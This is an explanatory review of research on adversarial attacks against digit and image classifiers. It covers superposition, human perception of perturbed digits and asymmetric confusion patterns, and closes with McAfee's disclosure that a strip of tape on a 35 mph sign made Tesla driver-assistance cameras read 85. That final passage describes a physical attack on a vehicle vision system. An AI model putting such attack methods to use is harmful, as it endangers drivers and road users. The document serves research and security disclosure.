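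Gorton and Lewis ran three experiments on the link between superposition and adversarial perturbations in general. The first two used toy networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them.

In the first, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often features were active. When features are rarely active, a network can store more of them without much interference on ordinary inputs, so they could control the amount of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

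The second experiment tested the reverse direction by training the toy networks on perturbed inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks were often harder to fool than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

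The third experiment used ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on their layers. A sparse autoencoder approximates each representation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Its errors should be larger when the layer contains more overlapping features. The errors were smaller for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many of the learned features as ordinary images did in the last stage of the network.

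Reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of superposition, and the researchers could not change the amount of superposition in a real network and observe the effect. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of the vulnerability and may be the main one. The experiments provide no evidence about which wrong class a network outputs, because the toy networks have no classes and the researchers did not examine the errors in the ImageNet experiment.

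A later toy experiment connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a network of the same kind 30 strong features and 70 faint ones to store. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at every level of sparsity tested, while an ordinarily trained network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. On this view, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store. But Elimadi made the strong features 30 times larger than the faint ones, and features in real digits may divide much less clearly into strong and faint.

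### Ten digits in a wide layer

Superposition is hard to avoid in a classifier with many categories. ResNet18 has to separate 1,000 ImageNet categories using a representation of 512 numbers, so its class vectors must overlap. A digit classifier has only ten class vectors, which could all lie at right angles to one another in the 32-number representation of the Toronto teaching network or the 1,024-unit layer used by Mądry and colleagues.

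The CIFAR-10 results suggest that overlap may matter little at ten dimensions. The correlation drops to 0.16. The average overlap of 0.12 is close to 1/9, the value for ten vectors spread out as evenly as possible, which would make every wrong class equally near. Attacks still changed the answer for roughly 85% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with about 80% at two dimensions. Something other than overlap between class vectors must therefore account for most of the vulnerability at ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient, but not necessary, to make a network vulnerable.

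High accuracy creates another difficulty. In experiments that started from a vision transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 100%. The class vectors were then about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between training runs. Standard MNIST networks are also close to perfect on ordinary images, so their class vectors might be just as evenly spaced. Yet their errors under attack are far from evenly spread, and many different networks misread 4s as 9s.

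Superposition can still occur in a wide layer, because a network may use only a few of the layer's dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384-number representations and no bottleneck, using increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. As the penalty increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Features other than the classes may overlap too. A network could keep its ten class vectors apart while an earlier layer stores hundreds of stroke fragments and slants in far fewer dimensions.

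Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition in MNIST networks directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features in a layer and calculated each feature's share p_i of the total activity. The effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ p_i ln p_i )

which equals the actual number when all the features are equally active and is lower when a few dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. A layer of 32 neurons with 64 equally active features would score 2.

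Bereska and colleagues found that whether adversarial training reduces superposition depends on the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. If superposition were the main cause of the vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features after training with PGD, while those with 512 units gained them, even when they had to separate all ten digits. A wide MNIST network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, are closer to the narrow MNIST networks, which may be why the two results differ.

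The number of features does not show which digits overlap, so the MNIST measurements do not show whether overlap helps turn 4s into 9s. An experimenter could test this by training MNIST networks with last layers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 dimensions and ranking the pairs of digits by the overlap of their class vectors before running an untargeted attack. If overlap determines which digits the networks confuse, the ranking should predict the confusion table well in the narrow networks and poorly in the wide ones. If 4s become 9s just as often with 100 dimensions and evenly spaced class vectors, this tendency must arise earlier in the network or in the images themselves.

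## Whether people see the resemblance

The explanations differ in what they predict people will see. If a network misreads a 4 as a 9 because the perturbation alters strokes, the image should contain some trace of the 9, and people should often be able to guess the network's answer. If the perturbation works through faint patterns or overlapping features, people should see only noise. They could still guess 9, but only because they know that 4s and 9s look alike. The geometric explanation allows either result, depending on how far the boundary tilts.

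### Which digit people read

Papernot and colleagues tested whether people still read their perturbed digits correctly. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3% of unaltered MNIST digits. They correctly named about 90% of digits perturbed with JSMA when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% when it had changed more. The average successful attack needed to change far fewer than 112 pixels.

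Most perturbed digits therefore remain readable. Papernot and colleagues counted the correct answers but did not break down the wrong ones, so their results do not show whether people who misread a digit tended to see the one the attack targeted.

*Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples* (Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 300 people each, one using JSMA and the other untargeted FGSM. People named single digits, judged whether two images showed the same digit, and rated the similarity of two images from 0 to 10.

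| | JSMA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed digits named correctly | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Perturbed digits named correctly | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Perturbed digit and its original correctly judged the same | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| Perturbed digit and target digit correctly judged different | 99.7% | 94.8% |
| Average total change | 54 | 296.1 |

The last row adds up the changes at all pixels, counting a change from blank to full ink as 1. The FGSM images had changed more than five times as much, which may be enough to explain why people misread them more often. The largest total for an FGSM image was 313.6, exactly the total from changing all 784 pixels by 0.4, so many of these images probably exceeded the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel. Harding and colleagues had chosen the most heavily changed images from each attack.

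People also rated FGSM images as closer to the target digit than JSMA images. FGSM may add some of the target's shape, or heavy noise could make a digit less distinct and so less obviously different from any other. The same-or-different judgements fit the noise explanation better, because with FGSM people made errors about as often when comparing the perturbed digit with its original (5.0%) as when comparing it with the target (5.2%). Ratings against a third digit, neither source nor target, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Harding and colleagues did not collect them.

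Participants noticed perturbations that didn't mislead them. With JSMA, every 50 additional fully changed pixels lowered the rated similarity between a perturbed digit and its original by about one point out of ten. The amount of change had no significant effect on how often participants named the digit correctly.

Perturbations within the budgets can change which digit people see if designed to do so. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) matched each MNIST image with the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to resemble it. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people who labelled the altered image agreed on a new digit.

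With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, 21% of automated attempts and 26% of handmade ones succeeded. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. Limiting the number of changed pixels instead gave a success rate of 55%, and in one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. JSMA changes more pixels than that on average to fool a network, yet most people still read the original digit afterward. If networks relied on the same shapes as people, the most efficient attacks on them should look more like the changes that Tramèr and colleagues made.

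### Guessing the machine's answer

People who read a perturbed 4 correctly may still notice a hint of another digit in it. Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested this in the fifth experiment of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruiting 200 people and keeping the results from 164. The participants saw 100 digits that Papernot and colleagues had perturbed with JSMA. They knew that a machine had misread each one, and guessed which of the other nine digits the machine had mistaken it for.

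Random guessing would match the machine's answer 11.1% of the time, and 89% of participants did better than that. For 73% of the images, more people chose the machine's answer than guessing would predict.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. On average, people agreed with the machine on 16% of the digits.

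Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. Over 100 images, guessing produces about 11 matches, so a person with 12 counts as above chance, just like a person with 100. Suppose everyone has a 16% chance of matching the machine on each image. People will then average 16 matches, give or take about 4, and about 89% of them will get at least 12, which is the share Zhou and Firestone reported. Even if everyone guessed at random, about 43% would get at least 12.

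The 89% is good evidence that the agreement is real, while the 16% shows how small it is. A person would average 16 matches by knowing the machine's answer for five or six of the 100 images and guessing the rest. (Dujmović and colleagues also express the average as 1.44 out of 9 images, but Zhou and Firestone say everyone saw all 100, which fits the 89% much better.)

The result for individual images is stronger than it may seem, because people's guesses would probably cluster on a few digits even if the perturbation gave them no information. For example, if 60% of people answered 9 for a particular 4 and 5% chose each of the other eight digits, only one of the nine possible targets would be above 11.1%. If people's guesses were unrelated to the targets, they should usually choose the machine's answer more often than chance for fewer than half the images, well below 73%.

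The perturbations were also unusually visible. Zhou and Firestone note that the attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, often in important parts of the digit. They doubt that people could guess the target when an attack makes tiny changes across a whole image, as FGSM can. They also do not claim that people mistook the digits for their targets. They compare the guesses to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one. A classifier cannot make that distinction because it must choose a label.

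Dujmović and colleagues suspect that people were making educated guesses from superficial features. They used abstract patterns that a network confidently classified as objects. When people chose between the network's label and three random labels, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the other labels also matched the pattern's visible features. For example, an orange curve that the network labeled a volcano could equally suggest a table lamp. In a digit, extra ink near the top might be a similar cue, since it could suggest either an 8 or a 9.

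### Images that do not start from a digit

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool an MNIST network. The algorithm makes random changes to images and keeps the changes that raise the network's confidence in a chosen digit. People chose from all ten digits, so they would agree with the network 10% of the time by chance. Agreement did not differ significantly from chance for images that looked like random noise, and was slightly above chance for images with regular, repeating patterns. Agreement was higher, at about 26% with ten categories, for images evolved to fool a network trained on photographs.

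This test differs from perturbing a real 4, which resembles a 9 whatever the attack adds. An evolved image doesn't start from a real digit and can differ from real handwriting by any amount. The near-chance agreement shows that an MNIST network can assign high confidence to patterns that mean nothing to people, as the non-robust features account would predict, but not that such patterns cause the errors on perturbed 4s.

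Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (*Controversial stimuli*, 2020) also started from noise but used two classifiers at a time. They adjusted each image until one classifier was confident that it showed, say, a 7 and the other that it showed a 3. At least one classifier had to be wrong, and people's answers could indicate which. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST images.

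When both classifiers were ordinary networks, the images were usually meaningless to people. Training a network on non-digit images as well did not change this. When one classifier had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget, people could see traces of its chosen digit.

A generative model predicted people's ratings better than the other eight classifiers. It learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image. When Golan and colleagues paired it with an ordinary network, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model chose. An image could look like a clear 7 to people while the ordinary network classified it as a 3 with high confidence. The generative model kept its advantage when the images started from real MNIST digits instead of noise.

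The second-best classifier, which scores an image by its pixel distance from the training images of each digit, predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks did. This counts somewhat against the idea that a network's more complex features bring its errors closer to human perception. But on unaltered MNIST digits, the ordinary networks predicted people's ratings better than either of these two classifiers, so they disagree with people mainly on unusual images.

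Attacks may also produce recognisable digits when the network can reconstruct its input. Qin, Frosst and colleagues built such a network for house numbers in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), and used differences between the input and its reconstruction to detect attacks. When attacks escaped detection, people often gave the resulting images the target label, but they didn't for successful attacks on ordinary networks. As with adversarial training, the resemblance is clearest when the network is designed to resist attacks.

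### Which digits people confuse with each other

A list of the digits that people find hard to tell apart would help check the confusion tables. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come close to providing one in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated nearly 20,000 digit-like images near classifiers' decision boundaries and collected 116,715 answers from 246 people. They counted an image as dividing people between its two intended digits if those digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%.

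The most successful pairs were 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, each with a success rate above 35%. The least successful, below 3%, were 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Under PGD, the network tested by Zheng and colleagues also tended to read 1s as 7s and to swap 4s and 9s, and its two most common errors for each digit included none of the three least successful pairs. But one of the networks that Catak and colleagues attacked misread 1s most often as 8s, which one would not expect from people's answers.

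The ranking has two weaknesses. Each image received only about six answers on average, so one person disagreeing with the others could be enough to count as a success. The images also came from classifiers, so a pair may rank low because the method could not produce a convincing mixture of the two digits.

For each image in the same data, Wei and colleagues measured how spread out people's answers were and how spread out a convolutional network's probabilities were. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.08, so the network's uncertainty barely predicted which images people found ambiguous. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. The network could therefore learn what makes a digit ambiguous to people, but training on the standard labels had done little to encourage this.

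### Perturbations that people barely notice

Later experiments on photographs found that even very small perturbations can influence people's choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same photograph, side by side and with no time limit. In one experiment, they perturbed one version towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat, even though the photograph might show an omelette.

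When no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the version predicted by the attack 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

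People saw the same pair of images in both conditions, but their choices changed depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so noise alone can't explain this result. In a further experiment, people preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image, to those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with edge strength. Veerabadran and colleagues think both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

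The patterns that networks use are therefore less distinct from the patterns that people see than the third explanation might suggest. But the effect may not carry over to MNIST digits, which are much plainer than photographs. Researchers could test this with the same design by perturbing a 4 towards 9 in one version and towards 0 in the other, then asking people which looks more like a 9.

### What a weak agreement supports

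Resemblance between the digits themselves may not explain the 16% agreement on JSMA digits. JSMA is a targeted attack, so the attacker chose whether a 4 should become a 9 or a 0. If the 100 images covered all combinations of source and target about equally, knowing which digits look alike would not help. A person who answered 9 for every 4 would be right for only one 4 in nine, and the matches beyond that rate would have to come from ink that the attack had added.

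That is modest evidence that some perturbations contain visible parts of the target digit, as the stroke explanation predicts. It doesn't rule out the other two explanations. Under the geometric explanation, adding ink where the target digit usually has it would also push a classifier that only compares pixels toward the target. Under the third, a perturbation can contain a few recognisable strokes but still work mostly through patterns that people do not see.

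Resemblance between digits could help much more with untargeted attacks. A person could ignore the perturbation and always name a lookalike, swapping 4 with 9, 1 with 7, 3 with 5, and 0 with 6, and answering 3 for both 2 and 8. If each source digit counts equally, these answers would match about 38% of the errors in Zheng and colleagues' PGD table. The pairings are invented and benefit from hindsight, but they show that people could predict many of a network's errors without seeing anything in the perturbation.

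An experimenter could separate these two sources of agreement by showing one group digits from an untargeted attack and another group the same digits without the perturbations. Both groups would guess which wrong digit a network had reported. If they did equally well, the similarity between the original digits would account for all of the agreement. If the group that saw the perturbed digits did better, the perturbations would have to contain visible information about the wrong digit.

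## Confusions that resemblance does not predict

An 8 looks as much like a 3 as a 3 looks like an 8, but the network attacked by Zheng and colleagues misclassified them unevenly. Of its misread 8s, 38.0% became 3s, while only 4.5% of its misread 3s became 8s. The errors between 5 and 6 were just as lopsided, since most misread 6s became 5s but few misread 5s became 6s. The network also misread 7s as 3s far more often than as 1s, and 5s as 9s about as often as 3s, which resemblance would not predict.

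### Errors that run mostly one way

Two digits can resemble each other equally and still be confused more often in one direction, because the shares of wrong answers for each source digit add up to 100%. Of the misread 3s, 77.0% are classified as 5s, which leaves only 23% for the other eight digits, including 8. No single digit dominates the misread 8s in this way, so 3 can account for a large share of them.

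Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023), in *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, found the same kind of imbalance in printed capital letters. They trained a convolutional network on thousands of fonts, then repeated small FGSM steps on each test image until the network misclassified it. Many of the errors were between similar letters, but often in one direction only. The network classified 591 As as Rs but only 33 Rs as As, and 383 Bs as Es but 10 Es as Bs. Kataoka and colleagues attribute this to nearest neighbours not always being mutual, since the nearest letter to A may be R while the nearest letter to R is K.

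The number of steps measures something different from the number of errors. Turning an O into a Q took 17.0 steps on average, while turning a B into an H took only 11.4, although O and Q look far more alike. The Bs that became Hs may have come from unusual fonts. Decorative letters tended to turn quickly into a similar letter, while letters in plain fonts often took many steps to turn into something quite different, such as an A into a G.

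The nearest-neighbour account can be checked against the digit tables. If the distance between two digits is the same in both directions, then in a chain that moves from each digit to its nearest neighbour, no move can be longer than the one before. Barring ties, the chain must therefore end in two digits that are each other's nearest neighbour, not in a longer loop. If we treat each digit's most common wrong answer as its nearest neighbour, the table from Zheng and colleagues fits this pattern. For example, 8 leads to 3, then 5, then 9, then 4, and 4 leads back to 9. The results for both networks that Catak and colleagues attacked with BIM also fit. Randomly chosen targets would fit about one time in three, so the fit in all three cases is modest evidence for a symmetric distance.

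A stricter test also allows for a general tendency to give certain answers. Suppose that

share of s read as t = R(s,t) · A(t) / (the sum of R(s,k) · A(k) over all wrong digits k)

where R(s,t) is a resemblance score that is the same in both directions, and A(t) is the network's general tendency to answer t. Now take three digits and multiply the shares around the loop, then do the same in the opposite direction. Both products contain the same scores and the same totals, so they should be equal.

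For 4, 7 and 9, the products of the confusion rates in the two directions are nearly equal. Going from 4 to 7 to 9 and back to 4 gives 0.079 × 0.225 × 0.475 = 0.0084, and the opposite direction gives 0.0065. For 3, 5 and 9, however, one direction gives 0.0340 and the other 0.0005, a ratio of about 65. No choice of resemblance and tendency scores can reproduce this difference. The network often reads 3s as 5s and 5s as 9s, but rarely reads 3s as 9s or 9s as 5s.

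The stroke explanation suggests another source of asymmetry, since erasing a stroke may be easier than adding one, but the PGD table does not show this pattern overall. On a calculator display, there are 21 pairs in which one digit contains all the bars of the other. In the table, the error that removes bars has the larger share in 9 of these pairs, and the error that adds bars does in 12. An 8 becoming a 3 by losing its left side and a 6 becoming a 5 by losing its lower left do fit the explanation, but these examples were selected because they are the two largest.

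The overlap between the class vectors for 3 and 8 is the same in both directions, so overlap alone can't explain the imbalance either. The explanation would also have to include competition, or a difference in how strongly the network represents the two digits.

Competition between wrong answers may also explain why Tian and colleagues found roughly symmetric tables for adversarially trained classifiers. Their tables count errors as a share of all images of a digit. The MNIST classifier still reads most of those images correctly under attack, so one common wrong answer takes less away from the others. Nobody has checked whether the imbalance in a standard network also shrinks when the attack is weak enough that the network still reads most images correctly.

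### A 7 read as a 3, and a 5 read as a 9

The calculator-display model fails to predict how a 7 is misread under either an L2 or an L-infinity budget. On the display, a 7 differs from a 1 by one bar and from a 3 by two, so under an L2 budget the 1 is closer. Under an L-infinity budget large enough to cross the decision boundaries, the model favours the digit that differs most, which for a 7 is the 6, at five bars. The network never read a 7 as a 6.

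Zheng and colleagues suggested that the perturbation moves and reuses the ink of the 7, but they did not test this. Their suggestion also doesn't explain why the 1 is less common, since a 1 could reuse most of a 7's ink too. The third explanation could account for the result if faint patterns separate 7s from 3s less strongly than they separate 7s from 1s. But nobody has measured such patterns for individual pairs of digits, and without measurements this explanation could fit any result.

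The attack may also have pushed the 7s past the nearest region. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, provide indirect evidence from photographs of 365 kinds of scene. When DeepFool, which stops just after crossing a boundary, made a large network misclassify a photograph, the wrong answer was the network's original second choice 65.8% of the time. With untargeted FGSM, the figure was 41.1%.

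Li and colleagues then kept running FGSM until another network assigned at least 90% confidence to its wrong answer. The accuracy of their method for guessing the network's original answer from the wrong one fell from 15.8% to 8.3%. They believe the usual wrong category often could not reach such high confidence, so the attack ended in a different one. PGD with a budget of 0.3 might likewise change the classification of a 7 first to 1 and then to 3. Running the attack on the same 7s with budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and so on would show whether they are classified as 1 at smaller budgets.

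Comparing digits by their strokes could help explain why the network read 5s as 9s, even though few people would name the 9 as the digit most like a 5. On a calculator display, adding the upper-right bar turns a 5 into a 9, while turning it into a 3 means moving a bar from one side to the other. But adding one bar also turns a 5 into a 6, and the network read only 11.5% of its misread 5s as 6s.

### Hard and easy targets for an attack that adds ink

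Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to try every wrong digit as a target. They began with one image of each digit and set selected pixels to full ink until the network gave the chosen wrong answer. With no limit on the number of pixels, they succeeded for all 90 combinations of source and target. The 97.1% success rate given earlier comes from a larger experiment, in which they made 270,000 attacks on 30,000 images and could change at most 14.5% of the pixels.

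As already mentioned, 1 and 7 were hard targets, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy ones. The starting digit mattered too. Attacks failed more often when they started from a 0, 2 or 8, and less often when they started from a 1, 7 or 9. Each of these results covers a whole group of digit pairs, so a resemblance between two particular digits can't explain them.

A failure rate at one limit is a crude measure, because two pairs can both reach 97% while one needs twice as many pixels. Papernot and colleagues therefore defined the hardness of a pair as

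H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average percentage of pixels changed at that success rate. They estimated it from nine limits between 0.3% and 38.3% of the pixels, using

H(s,t) ≈ Σ (τ_(k+1) − τ_k) · (ε_(k+1) + ε_k) / 2

with τ_k and ε_k the results at limit k. Suppose that raising the limit lifts the success rate for turning 4s into 9s from 50% to 90%, and the average change from 2% to 3% of the pixels. This step adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0 to the hardness. If turning 4s into 1s takes 6% and 8% at the same success rates, the step adds 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. One weakness is that a pair stuck at 60% success adds up over a shorter range and can look easier than it is.

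Hardness requires thousands of attacks. To predict it in advance, Papernot and colleagues defined the adversarial distance from an image X to a target t:

A(X,t) = 1 − (number of useful pixels) / (number of pixels)

A pixel is useful if adding ink there would raise the target digit's output and lower the combined output of the other digits. In practice, Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels. A distance near 1 means that few pixels help. The distances, averaged over 1,000 images, formed a pattern across the 90 digit pairs similar to that of the hardness scores, though Papernot and colleagues compared the two by eye.

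Adversarial distance counts useful pixels but ignores how useful each one is. In a linear classifier, a pixel affects the logits the same way in every image, so the distance would depend only on the target. Any difference between source digits must come from the network's nonlinearity. The distance therefore fits a pattern in which some targets are hard to reach from nearly every source.

The seven-segment model shows why a target with few strokes should be hard to reach for an attack that only adds ink. Let *a* be the number of bars in the target but not the source, and *b* the number in the source but not the target. The source starts with a lead of (*a* + *b*)/2. The attacker can light the *a* bars that the source lacks, and each closes the gap by 1. The target can overtake the source only if *a* is greater than *b*, so it must have more bars than the source.

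Under this rule, no other digit can become a 1, and only a 1 can become a 7. An 8 can't become any other digit because all its bars are already lit. The table compares the rule with the JSMA results and, in the last column, with the PGD results from Zheng and colleagues, counting every source digit equally. A dash means that Papernot and colleagues did not single out the digit as hard or easy.

| Digit | Bars | As a JSMA target | As a JSMA source | Share of all wrong answers under PGD |
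|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Easy | Hard | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | Hard | Easy | 5% |
| 2 | 5 | – | Hard | 8% |
| 3 | 5 | – | – | 16% |
| 4 | 4 | – | – | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | – | – | 20% |
| 6 | 6 | – | – | 6% |
| 7 | 3 | Hard | Easy | 9% |
| 8 | 7 | Easy | Hard | 9% |
| 9 | 6 | Easy | Easy | 15% |

The rule correctly predicts both hard targets and all three easy ones, although it doesn't explain why 6 is harder to reach than 0 or 9. It is less accurate for sources. For example, it predicts that 9, which has six bars, should be a hard starting point, but 9 was an easy one.

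The rule is also far too strict, since it allows at most 39 of the 90 pairs and JSMA produced all 90. In the model, ink does not affect the choice between two digits if it falls where both are blank. A trained network may treat such ink as evidence for one of them, which gives the attacker more ways to succeed.

If the ink argument is right, an attack that only removes ink should reverse the pattern, making 1 the easiest target and 8 the hardest. Papernot and colleagues ran such an attack 9,000 times, with a success rate of 64.7%. They suggest that removing ink leaves the network with less information to classify. They published no breakdown by digit, so the ink argument has support only from attacks that add ink.

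It also makes no prediction for PGD, which can both add and remove ink. The 0 was an easy target for JSMA but the rarest wrong answer under PGD, so a digit that one attack reaches easily may rarely result from another.

### Answers that networks favour or avoid

Among the images Harding and colleagues had available, untargeted FGSM never made the network read a 1 as a 0 or a 6, a 4 or a 5 as a 1, or a 7 as a 6. To hide these five gaps from the participants in their experiment, they filled them with JSMA images. They left the responses to those images out of the analysis.

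Most of the missing pairs look unalike, as resemblance would predict. The exception is a 4 read as a 1. Both digits have a vertical stem, and this error made up 8.1% of the misread 4s in the PGD table. But the wrong answer in all five missing pairs is 0, 1 or 6, the three rarest wrong answers in that table. The network may have given those answers rarely, whatever the original digit.

Researchers can use random noise to look for such tendencies without a source digit. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million noise images to a convolutional MNIST network, which classified most of them as 8. They suggest that an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. That explanation can't apply to every network, because the one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested tended to classify noise as 5 and never confidently classified it as 8. Borji and Lin also tested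 two networks of other designs, which never classified noise as 1.

Borji and Lin also averaged the noise images that the network classified as each digit. For the digits 0 to 7, these averages, called bias maps, looked recognisably like the digit. They then blended the maps into images of real digits. When the blend was 80% map and 20% real digit, the network chose the map's digit 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With equal parts, it did so 10.2% of the time. A network's strong preference on noise can therefore have very little effect on how it classifies a readable digit, though an attack would search for a more effective pattern than an average.

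Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, produce the clearest cases of bias towards particular wrong labels. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues recorded the most common wrong label for each ImageNet category and found that many categories led to the same few labels, which they had not chosen in advance. They hypothesise that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so shifting different photographs in the same direction moves many of them into those regions.

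*FG-UAP* (2022), a later paper, suggests a simpler reason. It reports that, for every network tested, the most common wrong answer was the category that the network assigned to the perturbation alone. The perturbation may act as a picture of that category and override the photograph. Neither result applies directly to the digit tables, because PGD calculates a new perturbation for each image. Researchers could still feed those perturbations to the network without the digits and count how often it classifies them as 5.

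In the PGD table, the network read 77% of the misread 3s as 5s, along with 66% of the misread 6s, 24% of the 8s and 21% of the 0s, but less than 2% of the 2s, 4s and 7s. The source digit must therefore matter, even if the network has a general tendency to answer 5. The four digits often misread as 5s all have a curve at the lower right, which might explain the pattern, but this is another resemblance noticed after the fact. A 9 can have the same curve, and the network read only 4.5% of its misread 9s as 5s.

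### Confident sources and single training runs

Some digits may be easier to attack because the network is less confident in them. Papernot and colleagues tracked the network's probabilities for all ten digits during their attacks. For the harder pairs, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped predicting the source digit, but the number of further changes needed to reach the target was about the same as for easier pairs. They link this to the network's greater confidence in some source digits, but give no figures for the relationship.

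The classifier's confidence in the source digit can't be the whole reason, because the same 8 is harder to turn into a 1 than into a 0. JSMA chooses pixels based on the target digit. When the target is a 1, few of the pixels it can darken will both raise the classifier's score for 1 and lower its score for 8.

Adversarially trained classifiers are also more robust on some digits than others. Tian and colleagues found a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least robust digits on MNIST, even though overall accuracy under attack was above 95%. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the categories stayed much the same across several attacks and training methods, which suggests that the ranking depends largely on the images.

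Such differences affect how often a digit is misread, but not directly which wrong answer replaces it. The shares in the PGD table are calculated only from misread images, so misreading a digit twice as often does not by itself raise its shares. An indirect effect is possible. Kataoka and colleagues found that letters that survived many steps often turned into dissimilar ones, and the same could happen to digits that a network classifies confidently, though this is a conjecture.

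The remaining possibility is that some of these confusions are specific to one training run. Misreading a 7 as a 3 was also the most common error for 7s in one of the two networks from Catak and colleagues discussed earlier, so it is probably not an accident of one training run. Misreading a 6 as a 5 and a 5 as a 9 were not the most common errors for those digits in either network, but the difference could come from the networks' designs instead of their training runs.

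How concentrated the confusions are seems to vary less from one experiment to another than which digits are confused. Li and colleagues attacked another MNIST network with untargeted FGSM and guessed the source digit from the wrong answer alone. They were right 40.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. In the PGD table, always guessing the most likely source for each wrong answer would be right 37% of the time. But most of the images that Li and colleagues' network wrongly put in its tenth class came from its first class, so if the classes run in order from 0 to 9, most of its wrong 9s had been 0s. In the PGD table, with every source counted equally, only 6% of the wrong 9s came from 0s, and the largest group came from 4s.

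Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve MNIST networks that shared a design and training data but were trained with different random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images perturbed to fool the whole group and 87.9% of images perturbed to fool just one member. Networks from different training runs must therefore largely share the same weaknesses.

*Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) shows that an attacker can nevertheless make such networks disagree. With four classifiers and 25 images labelled 0, the attack made each of the 15 possible groups of classifiers classify every image as 9 while the rest still classified it as 0. The attacker was looking for differences, so this doesn't show that the networks would make different errors under an ordinary untargeted attack.

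Neither experiment recorded which wrong digits the networks predicted most often. Training the same network ten times with different seeds and attacking each copy in the same way would show which of the unexpected pairs recur.

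## Speed-limit signs: why a taped 35 was read as 85

Every 3 on a US speed-limit sign has nearly the same shape, unlike handwritten 3s. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes how extending the middle bar of the 3 with about two inches of black tape made the cameras in two cars read 35 mph as 85. The cars were a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both from 2016, and their cameras were built around the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems.

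### From four stickers to one strip

McAfee, a security company, first tested its own classifier on webcam images of signs. The classifier still read signs correctly when the researchers covered part of them or put stickers in random places, but stickers designed to fool it made it read a stop sign as "Added Lane" and a 35 as a 45.

The researchers then tried stickers of this kind on a sign in front of the Teslas, and the camera read 85. They reduced the number of stickers from four to find out when the error would stop, but it persisted even with a single strip of tape.

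The wrong number could also change the car's speed. When the driver switched on the adaptive cruise control, the car took 85 mph as its set speed and began to accelerate, but the driver braked before it reached that speed. Stumpf (2020) reports in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the test stopped at 50 mph and that the car would still have slowed for traffic ahead.

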